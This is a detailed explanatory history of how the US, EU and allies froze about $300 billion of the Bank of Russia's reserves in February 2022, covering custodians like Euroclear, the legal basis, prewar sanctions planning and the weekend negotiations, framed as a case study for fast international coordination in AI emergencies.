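# The Western Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves in February 2022

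## Russia's reserves and why Western governments could block them

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. Within days the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked about $300 billion of the foreign reserves of Russia's central bank, the Bank of Russia. They also agreed to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The coalition was made up of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, and others that joined them, such as Switzerland and Australia. People who study AI emergencies ask about the episode because a dangerous AI system might spread, or grow in ability, within hours to weeks, and one government acting alone might not contain it. They want to know whether many governments can agree on a drastic measure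 and carry it out that quickly.

### What reserves are for

Reserves are the foreign currency, securities and gold that a central bank holds to support its currency and pay for imports. The Bank of Russia's list of purposes also includes maintaining confidence in the currency and providing a basis for borrowing abroad. Economists usually recommend holding enough to cover three months of imports. Aris (2022) reported in *West to sanction Russia's central bank* that Russia had enough to cover 17 months in early 2022.

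A central bank can support its currency by buying it. If Russian households rush to turn their rubles into dollars and few people want to make the opposite trade, the ruble falls until someone is willing to buy. The Bank of Russia can slow or stop the fall by selling dollars from its reserves in exchange for rubles, for as long as the dollars last. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the ruble lost half its value against the dollar, and the Bank of Russia spent $130 billion to steady it, according to *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest* (Gordon, 2022). It began selling from its reserves again on the day of the 2022 invasion. Dollars that the bank owns but cannot deliver to buyers do not help it defend the ruble.

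Governments keep reserves abroad, Gordon explains, to avoid costly cross-border transactions and to have direct access to foreign currency and debt markets. Dollars and euros also cannot be brought home except as banknotes, because they are otherwise balances at banks with access to the dollar system or somewhere in the euro system. A central bank can exchange these balances for gold and store it in a vault, but gold pays no interest, and the bank has to find a buyer for it before it can use it to defend the currency.

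### Entries in other people's books

Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* divided Russia's roughly $630 billion in reserves into about $300 billion in securities, $160 billion in deposits, $130 billion in gold, and $25 billion in special drawing rights, claims that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issues to its members. The gold was in vaults in Russia, but nearly all the rest existed as entries in the ledgers of institutions outside the country.

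A deposit is simply a debt that a bank owes its customer. Securities work a little differently, because a custodian usually stands in between: a bank or depository that holds them for the owner and carries out the owner's orders. For Russia the custodian that mattered most was Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository with more than €45 trillion of clients' assets on its books in 2026. New Lines Institute's *Resolving Accountability Over Russian State Assets* (2025) follows a single Canadian government bond through the chain:

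1. The Bank of Russia owns the bond, so Canada owes it money. Euroclear keeps the record and handles the interest payments.
2. The bond matures. Canada repays it by transferring Canadian dollars to an account in Euroclear's name at a bank in Canada, and its debt is gone.
3. The Canadian bank now owes Euroclear the money, and Euroclear owes the same sum to the Bank of Russia.

In ordinary times the third stage might last only moments, until the owner told Euroclear to reinvest the cash or pay it out. Since February 2022 Euroclear has not been allowed to carry out such orders, so the cash has stayed there. By September 2024 Russian assets worth €176 billion had turned into cash at Euroclear in this way. Sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of Euroclear Bank's €241 billion balance sheet in June 2026, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).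 The figure was €204 billion at the end of September, according to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026). These figures include some assets that are not reserves. In 2024 the Bank of Russia owned about nine tenths of the total, and other sanctioned Russians owned the rest.

A custodian follows the law of the country where it is based, whoever the client is. The coalition could therefore block Russia's reserves by forbidding a fairly small number of institutions to follow the Bank of Russia's instructions, without having to find or seize the assets. An EU regulation was enough to freeze the account at Euroclear in Brussels. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the Bank of Russia in a claim against Euroclear over the frozen money, and Euroclear lost its appeal in July, but the judgment does not unfreeze the account. Euroclear says that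 it does not recognise the court's jurisdiction and that EU law does not recognise such claims.

### Freeze, transaction ban and confiscation

A freeze, which European officials prefer to call immobilisation, stops an owner from using or moving assets but leaves the ownership unchanged. In February 2022 it was mostly imposed through a legal ban on transactions. The EU prohibited any transaction related to the management of the Bank of Russia's reserves and assets, and the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued a similar ban. With these transactions prohibited, the bank's bonds and deposits could not be sold or moved. The American ban also covered any foreign exchange transaction on the bank's behalf, so it restricted new business as well as existing balances.

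The February 2022 measures froze Russia's reserves but did not confiscate them, which would have meant taking ownership. *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains why the difference matters in law. By long custom, states do not seize each other's property. A state may take otherwise unlawful "countermeasures" against a state that has broken fundamental rules, but on the usual view these should be temporary and reversible. A government can lift a freeze and leave the owner with its assets, but it can't easily undo a confiscation once it has spent the money. Supporters of confiscation reply that the same doctrine allows measures to make an aggressor pay compensation. Some lawyers object that only the injured state, here Ukraine, may take countermeasures at all. If they are right, their objection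 also counts against the freeze, to the extent that the freeze needs to be justified as a countermeasure.

Domestic law mattered more to how quickly governments could act. According to Brookings' *Why do the U.S. and its allies want to seize Russian reserves*, US officials, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, indicated that the administration could not seize reserves without action by Congress. Congress gave the president that power only in April 2024, and most of the other countries would have had to change their laws too. The coalition could hardly have acted that weekend in February 2022 if it had insisted on confiscation.

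Removing a bank from SWIFT hampers its payments but does not freeze its assets. SWIFT is a messaging network based in Belgium and holds no money. Banks use it to send each other payment instructions, then debit and credit the accounts on their own books. A bank that loses its connection keeps its deposits and may still send instructions by other means, though more slowly and with more risk of error. The transaction ban would have immobilised the reserves even if every Russian bank had stayed connected to SWIFT.

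### Fortress Russia

Russia had spent years preparing for sanctions of this kind. Its reserves grew from $368 billion to $630 billion in the seven years before the invasion. *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, ranked them fifth in the world at the end of 2021, behind those of China, Japan, Switzerland and India. Part of the growth came from a budget rule under which the state put surplus oil and gas revenue into foreign currency. Commentators called the result "Fortress Russia".

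The Bank of Russia's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament in April 2022 that the bank had been building two safety cushions since 2014 (Bank of Russia, 2022). One was for a financial crisis, when everybody wants dollars and euros. The other, made up of gold and Chinese renminbi, was for a geopolitical crisis in which Russia might lose access to most reserve currencies. Gold and renminbi made up 35% of the reserves in mid-2021, which supports her account, although by the time she spoke she had every reason to present the reserves as far-sighted.

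Russia's gold and renminbi could not serve the same purpose as its reserves in G7 currencies. Nabiullina conceded that same month that they "do not give us the opportunity to manage the situation" in the domestic currency market (Interfax, 2022). A central bank that wants to intervene on a large scale needs assets that trade freely in deep markets, and the KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, notes that these are hard to find outside the G7 currencies. Russia could have made its reserves safe from sanctions by giving up much of their usefulness, but it did this with only about a third of them.

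Russia did move out of the dollar before the war. In 2018 the Bank of Russia sold much of its stock of US government bonds. Dollars made up 22.2% of its assets in June 2020 and 16.4% a year later, according to the asset management report it published shortly before the war (Bank of Russia, 2022). By 1 January 2022 the share had fallen to 10.9%, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*. But over those eighteen months the euro's share rose from 29.5% to 33.9%, a gain equal to about two fifths of the dollar's loss. This protected Russia against Washington acting alone. Ivan Tkachev, economics editor of the Russian news outlet RBK, told Aris that the government "genuinely believed the EU wouldn't join these measures". This is only a journalist's reading of the Kremlin, but the growing euro holdings are hard to explain otherwise.

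### How much could the coalition reach?

When the war began, the newest breakdown of the reserves was for 30 June 2021, because the Bank of Russia published such data with a delay of at least six months. Observers could estimate how much a freeze would block by multiplying the shares in that breakdown by a more recent total, either about $630 billion for the end of 2021 or $643.2 billion for 18 February 2022. The last column of the table shows the bank's later figures for the start of 2022, as listed in a Reuters explainer on the website of the radio station WKZO.

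| Currency | Share, June 2021 | Applied to $630bn | Applied to $643bn | Reported for start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 32.3% | $203bn | $208bn | $207bn |
| US dollar | 16.4% | $103bn | $105bn | $67bn |
| Pound sterling | 6.5% | $41bn | $42bn | $37bn |
| Yen | 5.7% | $36bn | $37bn | $36bn |
| Canadian dollar | 3.0% | $19bn | $19bn | $19bn |
| Australian dollar | 1.0% | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn |
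| All six (rounded) | 64.9% | $409bn | $417bn | $372bn |

The rest of the reserves was in gold (21.7%), renminbi (13.1%) and Singapore dollars (0.3%). By this count, the coalition could block a little over $400 billion, about 65% of the reserves. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, later gave a figure of $300 billion, so the estimate is more than $100 billion too high.

About $40 billion of that difference comes from old data. The Bank of Russia kept cutting its dollar holdings in the second half of 2021, and the dollar row of the table accounts for almost all of the fall from the estimates to the reported holdings. The larger totals also include special drawing rights, which are held at the IMF and which national sanctions cannot reach.

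The rest of the gap is harder to pin down. It arises because the currency of an asset does not show where it is held. A freeze reaches assets held by institutions in the coalition's jurisdictions, and dollar assets can be held outside the United States. Elina Ribakova, then deputy chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, estimated at the time that only $38.6 billion was in US banks and that the other dollars were elsewhere, some of them as banknotes in Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Central Bank Assets* (2025) puts American holdings at about $5 billion. If that is right, even Ribakova's estimate was far too high. The Bank of Russia published a chart of its reserves by country, but it classified them by who had issued the bond or taken the deposit, so a French bond was counted under France wherever the custodian was. The chart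 does not name Belgium, where most of the frozen reserves turned out to be held.

New Lines Institute used Euroclear's accounts and government statements to try to trace the reserves Russia held in Western currencies at the end of 2021. These totaled $376.3 billion, or $362.7 billion at September 2024 exchange rates, and the institute could locate between $270 billion and $290 billion. The amounts it found in pounds and in Canadian and Australian dollars match the 2021 holdings to within a few billion, so nearly all the missing $72–93 billion is in euros and US dollars. The Bank of Russia may have moved some of it home or to China in the last weeks before the invasion, and some may be in countries that have published nothing about their holdings. The institute does not choose between these explanations.

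Poor disclosure probably explains a fair part of the uncertainty over how much each country holds. The US Treasury has classified the full US total. Novinite's *Belgium Stands Alone as Other Nations Stay Silent on Russia's Frozen Assets* reports that most governments thought to hold the money declined to give journalists exact figures. Luxembourg said it held less than €10,000, whereas research for the European Parliament had put the sum at €10–20 billion.

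The figure of $300 billion is approximate, and nobody has publicly counted the frozen reserves. The Congressional Research Service puts them at about $280 billion. Caprile and colleagues give €210 billion for the EU, €260 billion for the EU and the other G7 countries together, and perhaps nearly €300 billion worldwide. All of these are near half of Russia's reserves. Estimates on the weekend of the decision ranged from 40% to 60%, and the leaders who announced the measure on 26 February gave no figure.

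## Preparations from November 2021 to the invasion

The governments that announced the freeze on 26 February 2022 had been preparing sanctions against Russia since November 2021. By the eve of the invasion, they had agreed to restrict exports to Russia, and the United States had bank sanctions ready for the first day. Accounts differ on whether anyone had also planned to freeze the reserves.

### The warning

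Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026) dates the first hints of an invasion plan to the spring of 2021, when Russian troops began massing near Ukraine. The evidence became much stronger in October, when US intelligence detected a renewed build-up. The Washington Post's *The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead of* reports that American officials briefed Britain, France and Germany in detail on their top-secret evidence when G20 leaders met at the end of that month, almost four months before the invasion.

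Despite the briefings, some of the European officials who negotiated the sanctions still doubted that Russia would invade, The Wall Street Journal reported a few weeks into the war. The US government also took the unusual step of publishing intelligence about Russia's military preparations and covert operations. Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, argues that these disclosures, together with military restraint and a willingness to negotiate, helped Washington win allied support by making it hard for Russia to blame anyone else for the war. He admits that the effect is difficult to measure.

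Sanctions were central to the planning because President Biden had ruled out sending troops. Few of the planners expected the threat of sanctions to work. *Many of Biden's own aides didn't think his Russia sanctions plan would* (Wadhams, 2022), a Bloomberg report from the morning of the invasion, cites more than a dozen current and former officials who doubted that sanctions would change Putin's behaviour. Officials who expected deterrence to fail still had good reason to prepare, since the government would need sanctions to impose once the war began.

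### The Tiger Team

Poor planning had contributed to the disorderly American withdrawal from Kabul in the summer of 2021, and the White House wanted to do better. Staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, proposed a "Tiger Team" to work full time on a possible invasion. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, approved its charter. Alex Bick, the council's director for strategic planning, led it, according to UVA Batten's *Why the War in Ukraine Matters* (2024).

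Hoffman (2025), in *War in Ukraine*, summarises a chapter that Bick later wrote about the team. In late 2021 the team assessed how likely an invasion was and what the United States could do about it. It tested its assumptions in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond at each turn. It also wrote a playbook of responses for the president, worked out in advance. Silverado, a policy group that staged a similar televised exercise with NBC News shortly before the invasion, said the playbook was for the allies as well as the United States.

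Bick argues that such a team is useful because the heads of government departments spend their time on whatever is most urgent, so ideas for a crisis still months away get little attention unless developing them is somebody's job. He thinks the team helped, though he admits it sometimes failed to imagine what was coming.

### Calls and "confessionals"

The Treasury began the work with allies. Shortly before Thanksgiving (25 November), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met intelligence, defence and diplomatic officials in the White House Situation Room, and they concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade. Yellen offered to ask her counterparts in Europe and elsewhere to start preparing an economic response, the Journal reported, and she began calling them after the holiday. Her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, and Elizabeth Rosenberg, an assistant secretary, led the coordination from Washington.

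Daleep Singh, the deputy national security adviser for international economics, was the main contact at the White House. He had worked at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and had helped design the 2014 sanctions. In December he began talking regularly with Björn Seibert, who ran the office of European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Jonathan Black was Singh's regular counterpart in London, according to ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, an interview with Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who wrote a history of American sanctions.

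Unusually, von der Leyen's own office ran the EU's side of the work. The Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) attributes this choice to an earlier embarrassment over sanctions on Belarus. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, and governments had bargained for so many exemptions for their own industries that those sanctions were much weaker than planned.

Seibert met national representatives four or five at a time, in meetings officials called "confessionals". He asked which exports each country could accept restricting, and where a measure would run into legal or political trouble at home. Small groups made leaks less likely. They probably also made it easier for a government to admit to a weakness, because most of the others were not in the room. The drawback was that so much depended on Seibert. An EU diplomat told the Financial Times that he was the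 only person on the European side who could see the whole picture.

A senior State Department official told the same newspaper that top US officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls and video conferences with the EU and its member states. That comes to between 140 and 240 hours over the fourteen to sixteen weeks before the invasion. In *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities*, a speech at the Brookings Institution, Singh (2024) recalled that Sullivan had also "worked the phones with allies every day, for months".

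Fishman agreed with his interviewer that officials often used ordinary phones because they wanted Russian intelligence to listen. A president's threat of sanctions is less likely to be a bluff when officials in several capitals are visibly drafting them. This openness suited bank sanctions and export controls, which Russia could do little to escape at short notice, but warning of a reserve freeze would have given the Bank of Russia time to move its money.

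### Export controls agreed before the war

Washington wanted to use export controls to deny Russia semiconductors, computers, lasers, sensors and aircraft parts. Its main legal instrument was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which US officials read as allowing them to block even foreign goods if the maker had used American equipment, software or designs. The United States had used the rule in 2020 against a single company, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Singh and his colleagues had to start this work early because they were rewriting the rule to cover a whole economy.

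Europe had far more trade to lose than the United States. The EU exported about $100 billion of goods to Russia in 2021, while the United States exported less than $10 billion directly. Many EU officials hesitated, and winning over most of them was not enough. If one member state left a product off its list of restricted exports, a Russian company could import it through that state from a country that did restrict it. The lists therefore had to match, item by item, across the EU and the United States. EU specialists needed three days just to translate the American product codes into European ones.

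In early February Rosenberg and officials from the Commerce and State Departments flew to Brussels and spent hours at the Commission going through the plan. Similar meetings that month in Paris, London and Berlin often lasted six hours, according to *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine, you're not going*, an Associated Press report (Boak, 2022). When talks stalled, the American negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. She told her counterparts that they would not want to be the ones holding out once people were dying in Ukraine. All of them agreed before the invasion. The two sides also decided that the United States would police American companies, while the EU and its member states would police European ones.

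Spending three days translating codes did little harm during months of preparation, but it would have been a serious delay after the invasion, because leaders announced the freeze less than three days after the first attacks. Export controls need a list of products, but a ban on transactions with one central bank does not, so governments could leave the freeze until later than the controls.

### Powers and precedents

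The negotiators could also draw on two decades of American experience with financial sanctions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let the US Treasury bar any financial institution involved in money laundering from the American financial system. The first country the Treasury threatened under this law was Ukraine, in 2002. Treasury officials also negotiated access to SWIFT data on suspected terrorists' payments, which helped them trace the money.

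Stuart Levey, who became the Treasury's first under-secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence in 2004, used these methods against Iran. The United States had banned its own companies from trading with Iran since the 1990s, so it had little trade left to cut off. Levey instead went to the heads of more than 100 foreign banks and showed them evidence that Iran was using their services to finance its nuclear programme. Many left Iran to protect their reputations. A 2010 law let him threaten the rest more forcefully, because it required the government to cut off foreign banks that kept doing certain business with Iran.

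Between 2010 and 2014, by Fishman's figures, Standard Chartered paid fines of about $1 billion, HSBC about $2 billion and BNP Paribas about $9 billion. New York's financial regulator also threatened to take away their licences. This history mattered in 2022 because a freeze works only if banks and custodians obey it at once, and by then any large bank knew that handling a forbidden payment could lead to a large fine or the loss of its licence.

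The United States had also sanctioned central banks before, those of North Korea, Iran and Venezuela. The Iranian case came closest to what the coalition later did to Russia. The Obama administration at first resisted sanctions on Iran's central bank, because that bank collected the country's oil revenue. If buyers could not pay it, Iranian oil might vanish from the market and prices would jump. The Senate voted for the measure anyway, by 100 to 0, and the administration negotiated two exceptions:

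- Banks in a country could go on paying for Iranian oil if the country significantly reduced its purchases every six months.
- The payments had to go into an account in the buyer's country, and Iran could spend the money only on trade with that country.

Within 18 months, about $100 billion of Iran's oil money had accumulated in such accounts. American officials had therefore already seen that they could freeze a central bank's money abroad without confiscating it, and that an exemption could keep oil flowing while they did so.

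Russia was a much harder case because its economy was several times the size of Iran's or Venezuela's, and those earlier targets had been largely isolated from world trade. The United States had also been able to act against Iran mostly alone, by threatening to cut banks off from the dollar. After Russia's shift from dollars to euros, an American ban alone would not have reached a large part of its reserves. American and European officials had earlier sanctions laws they could amend, but nobody had used these powers against a central bank of this importance or could be sure how other countries that held dollars and euros would react.

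### What was ready on 23 February

American politicians and officials had been publicly threatening sanctions for months. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on 7 December, *Update on U.S. Russia Policy* (2021), the committee's chair, Bob Menendez, spoke of "the mother of all sanctions". The administration gave its first detailed list of measures in early January, according to Axios' *Sullivan seeks advice from Russia hawks ahead of talks on Ukraine* (2022). These measures would cut off Russia's largest financial institutions and ban exports of technology that Russia's defence and consumer industries needed.

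In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia Ukraine Economic Deterrence* (2022), held on 25 January, one official said "the gradualism of the past is out" and promised that sanctions would start at the top of the escalation ladder. The official called US-EU agreement on financial sanctions remarkable and said the two sides were comparing which banks to target, how severely and how quickly.

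On the same call, a second official explained how the allies were preparing for a cut in Russian gas. Russia normally sent about 40 billion cubic metres a year to Europe through Ukraine but had already halved that flow. The allies planned to ask many producers for a little extra each, since few had much to spare. European storage would cover the first weeks while the extra cargoes were on their way. The official said this advance work would cut the response time from months to days or weeks. It also made sanctions easier for European governments to accept, because it reduced Russia's ability to retaliate against them.

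The American plan centred on what Fishman calls the Day Zero package, the sanctions that would take effect as soon as Russia invaded. It combined severe measures against Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks, with the export controls. Biden had decided to spare Russian oil because US inflation was at its highest in four decades. The table shows how far each measure had come by the eve of the invasion.

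| Measure | State on 23 February 2022 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Sberbank and VTB | Ready for the first day | ChinaTalk |
| Export controls | Agreed with the allies | Boak |
| Replacement gas for Europe | Contingency plans with suppliers | White House |
| Drastic limits on Russian banks' euro payments | US hopes given up | Wadhams |
| SWIFT cut-off | Discussed, no decision to use it | Wadhams |
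| Aggressive sanctions on oil sales | Rejected by Biden | ChinaTalk |
| Reserve freeze | Not yet presented to allies | Boak |

Despite earlier talk of starting with the harshest sanctions, Biden began with modest measures. On 22 February, after Russia had recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, he announced sanctions on two state-linked banks and some members of the Russian elite, along with restrictions on the sale of Russian government debt. The next day he added sanctions on the company that had built Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Officials said they were holding harsher measures back.

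The planners had misjudged how far their own leaders would go. Fishman says that within 24 hours of the invasion, the Day Zero package looked much too weak. Adeyemo told the Journal that when the invasion came "we kind of understood what plays we were going to call". That was true of the banks and the export controls, but less clearly true of the reserves.

### Was the freeze planned?

The strongest claims that the freeze was planned in advance come from the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on New Economic Restrictive Measures* (2022), held on 28 February, the day the US ban took effect. A reporter asked whether the allies had followed a script or had moved faster than expected. An official replied that "we've been talking about taking this action for months", and that they had considered when to use it, how it would work and how much coordination it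 would need. Earlier in the call, an official described the freeze as the result of months of preparation "across our respective governments".

Three weeks later, two senior officials gave Boak a different account, saying that the administration had at first kept the planned freeze secret from its allies because it feared Russia would hear of it and move its money. By their account, the administration raised the plan only after the invasion, when pictures of the bombing led the Europeans to agree almost at once. The Japan Times (2023) likewise reported that Sullivan's team had a plan for the freeze and shared it with only a small group because of Russian intelligence.

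These accounts support the claim that Americans discussed the freeze before the war. They weaken the claim that governments prepared it together, because allies cannot have spent months planning a measure that Washington was hiding from them. The "dozens" of calls and meetings since November that the White House cited were evidently about sanctions in general. Officials also had an obvious reason to stress unity and foresight on 28 February, since they wanted Russia and the markets to believe that the coalition was in control.

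The Financial Times reported that the freeze was not the priority of prewar planning, which dealt more with which banks to cut off from SWIFT. Its article relies partly on European officials, who would have seen little of a plan the Americans were keeping to themselves. Fishman, who interviewed many of the American participants, gives a similar account in CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an extract from his article in The Atlantic. He says the option was so extreme that it had "never received thorough vetting" in either America or Europe. But he also says that Singh took Biden's threat of the most severe sanctions ever to mean exactly this measure.

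Most of these accounts can be reconciled if a few people in the White House discussed the freeze for months and told almost nobody. The allies would then have spent their time on other measures, and the specialists who might have found problems with the freeze would never have examined it. The White House's claim of joint preparation does not fit this explanation, nor does Fishman's stronger statement to ChinaTalk that the freeze had seemed too radical "to even consider" before the invasion. He may have meant that political leaders would not consider it, in which case Singh and a few colleagues could still have done so.

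It is harder to tell how far those few people had got, but Yellen's actions on Saturday 26 February suggest that they had not got very far. With a deal close and European officials growing impatient, she was still reviewing the details. She worried that other countries would become less willing to hold dollars if the United States froze a major central bank's reserves. That was the most obvious objection to the measure, and a finished plan would have dealt with it. Her department also included OFAC, which would have to write and enforce the American ban. The Journal reports that US officials had only a few hours to weigh the danger to the dollar after they learned that Russia was trying to move its assets.

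However, a Treasury official said on 28 February that he and Yellen had been talking to financial regulators since late 2021 to understand the possible side effects of the actions Biden was considering. He was answering a question about the risks of the freeze, so the freeze may have been one of those actions. But he did not say that it was, and the bank sanctions alone would have been reason enough to consult regulators.

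The public record from before the invasion does not show whether officials had already planned the freeze. On the call of 25 January, a reporter pointed out that Putin had built up reserves to withstand a shock. An official answered by recalling how much Russia had spent defending the ruble in 2014, and did not mention freezing the reserves. Wadhams's list of the measures that officials were holding back does not include the freeze either. These omissions could mean that the plan was secret or that there was no plan.

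A small group of Americans had probably thought through the freeze in outline before the invasion, but the US Treasury secretary had not approved it and US allies had not agreed to it. The months of preparation still helped, because the officials who had to arrange the freeze already knew and trusted one another and could use legal tools that had been tested.

The officials' explanation for their secrecy is plausible, since the Bank of Russia did try to move assets that weekend. But they had another reason to wait. Singh recalled in 2024 that even as Russian tanks crossed the border, it was "no sure thing" that the allies would agree to severe sanctions. He also thought imposing them before an invasion would have split the allies. If Washington had proposed the freeze in December, the allies might have refused and the plan might have leaked. Keeping it secret also meant nobody could use it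 as an explicit threat to deter Putin. The idea was not hard to come up with. A few hours after the invasion began, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sent Washington her own written proposal for action against the Bank of Russia.

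## How the leaders agreed between 24 and 26 February

Freeland was discussing a freeze of Russia's reserves two days before the invasion. On Tuesday 22 February Ukraine's culture minister, Oleksandr Tkachenko, urged her to push for one before Russia could move the money, Scherer and Nickel reported for Reuters. She began calling her American counterparts the same day. On Wednesday she spoke to Yellen, who thanked her for Canada's partnership on sanctions, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2022) of the call.

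### Thursday: a proposal and two summits

Freeland's written plan went to the US Treasury and the State Department on Thursday 24 February. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, raised the idea at an emergency meeting of G7 leaders that day. The G7 still regarded a freeze as an extreme measure. Canada could achieve little alone, and the freeze needed the consent of the EU and the United States.

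EU leaders met in Brussels that evening. Any one of the 27 governments could block a sanction, and Italy and Germany, both large buyers of Russian gas, had a lot to lose if Russia retaliated. The leaders quickly approved the export controls and bank sanctions that officials had prepared over the winter. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, then spoke to them by video. "I might not see you again because I'm next on the list," he said. The Wall Street Journal reported that his words led European officials to call for tougher action.

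At the same summit, Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, pushed for sanctions on the Bank of Russia. An EU official told the Financial Times that Draghi argued Russia could use its reserves to cushion the sanctions the EU already had. It could prop up a sanctioned bank whose customers were withdrawing their savings, and keep supporting the ruble for a long time.

Draghi's support mattered more because Italy had often hesitated over sanctions. A senior State Department official also credited Germany, whose decision to give up the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline that week showed other Europeans "that sacred cows would have to be sacrificed". The freeze also cost Europe less than the export controls, because European companies did not have to give up sales and Russian gas could keep flowing as long as governments exempted the payments for it.

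### Reports that Russia was moving its money

Soon after the summit, the Journal reported, European officials learned that the Bank of Russia had contacted commercial custodians about moving some of its assets out of the West. Officials in Washington heard similar rumours. Scherer and Nickel cite officials in Washington who said that such European warnings sped up their work over the weekend.

It is uncertain when the Bank of Russia began trying to bring its assets home. On Monday 28 February a US official told reporters that it had been trying "ever since the leaders made their announcement on Saturday", according to the White House transcript. If the attempts began only then, they cannot explain why the leaders hurried to make the announcement. An EU official told the Financial Times that the Russians "didn't pick up on it until too late", which also suggests that the bank was not already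 moving its money on Thursday night or Friday.

The bank may have made some inquiries before the announcement and many more after it. The early ones may have been routine, since the bank had started selling foreign currency on Thursday to support the ruble and needed cash to continue. All of these accounts rely on Western officials, and none names a custodian or gives an amount. Even without proof, the officials had reason to hurry, because if the reports were true, they could lose much of what they hoped to freeze by waiting.

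### Saturday: waiting for Washington

In the White House, Singh had been pressing for the freeze since at least Friday. Biden liked to say that "big nations don't bluff", and Singh wanted him to live up to it. According to Fishman, Singh's European counterparts assured him that their governments would follow if the White House was ready to act.

On Saturday morning, staff gathered in Sullivan's office in the West Wing and waited for Biden to join them on a secure line. The Japan Times reported that they hoped the shock of a freeze would stop the war or at least severely hamper Russia's ability to fight it. In Brussels, von der Leyen phoned other governments all day. By then a deal was close, but Yellen had not finished reviewing the measure.

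Biden could legally have overruled Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen. In practice he would not act without her support, according to the interviewer in ChinaTalk's conversation with Fishman. The Treasury would also have to answer for the ban's effects on the financial system.

### Yellen's worry about the dollar

Yellen feared that freezing the reserves would lead other countries to hold fewer dollars. Central banks keep much of their money in dollars, mostly in US government bonds, and their demand helps the United States borrow cheaply, run large deficits and absorb economic shocks. She did not want to risk these advantages to punish Putin.

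Her case was strong. US officials described Russia's reserves as an insurance policy against exactly this sort of crisis, and a senior European official compared the freeze to a bank refusing to release a customer's emergency savings in an emergency. Any government that could imagine a serious quarrel with Washington would notice. Russia, unlike Iran or Venezuela, was a large trading economy, so China or Saudi Arabia could more easily see themselves in its position.

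The coalition would also be risking damage that might build up slowly over decades for a hoped-for effect on one war. Even if it later lifted the freeze, other central banks would remember it. Most of the money was not in dollars, so the United States would be risking the dollar's standing as the world's main reserve currency for a measure that would mostly block other currencies.

The best reply was that the main alternatives to the dollar would be subject to the same freeze. When the United States sanctioned Russian companies without Europe in July 2014, American bank executives complained that business would move from the dollar to the euro. Such a shift was much less likely if the EU, Britain and others acted at the same time. Adeyemo later told the Financial Times that Russia "really couldn't find another convertible currency". Other worried central banks would have the same difficulty,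 unless they accepted the drawbacks of gold and renminbi.

This reply gives central banks a reason not to swap dollars for euros, but they could still hold smaller reserves in both. It also depends on the coalition staying together, since a large financial centre that refused to join could offer central banks a safe place for their reserves.

### The call from Draghi

The Europeans grew anxious that Russia would find out about the plan. "We were all waiting around, asking, 'What's taking so long?'" an EU official told the Financial Times. Von der Leyen phoned Draghi and asked him to work out the details directly with Yellen. Draghi and Yellen had known each other since he ran the European Central Bank and she ran the Federal Reserve, and by the evening they had agreed.

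Nobody has published a record of what Draghi said, but Fishman told ChinaTalk that Draghi personally assured Yellen that the freeze was acceptable. Draghi was well placed to do this because he could speak about the risks as a former central banker and, as the leader of a large euro country, could show that Europe would expose its own currency to the same danger. If he addressed the fear of a shift from dollars to euros, he answered the part of Yellen's objection that Europe could do something about.

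Accounts differ on why Yellen delayed. The Financial Times describes her as poring over the fine print, which suggests that she accepted the measure and wanted to get the details right. In Fishman's account, she opposed the freeze itself until Draghi persuaded her, and the United States agreed within hours. Accounts also differ on who asked Draghi to call her. ChinaTalk's interviewer says it was Sullivan, while the Financial Times, citing EU officials, says it was von der Leyen. Both may have asked him, since both were waiting for her answer.

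### A promise before a legal text

The leaders of six G7 countries and the European Commission announced their agreement in the *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (European Commission, 2022) at 5 p.m. in Washington, 11 p.m. in Brussels. Japan was the only G7 country missing, although writers often describe the statement as the G7's. Twenty-four of the EU's 27 member states had not signed either, and their governments still had to approve the EU's part.

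In the statement, the leaders committed to removing "selected Russian banks" from SWIFT, but did not name the banks. They also promised measures to stop the Bank of Russia from using its reserves "in ways that undermine the impact of our sanctions". Other commitments dealt with the assets of rich Russians, the sale of citizenship to them, and disinformation. The leaders promised to act "within the coming days", Anchorage Daily News (2022) reported that day.

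The statement did not say that the reserves would be frozen. On a background call that evening, two reporters asked whether the United States would put the Bank of Russia on its main sanctions list, which would block its assets, or do something less. "We're still finalizing the specific execution modality," the official on the call replied, according to the White House transcript (2022). He said that the measures could cover both the bank's transactions and its assets. Fishman later made clear that the official was Singh.

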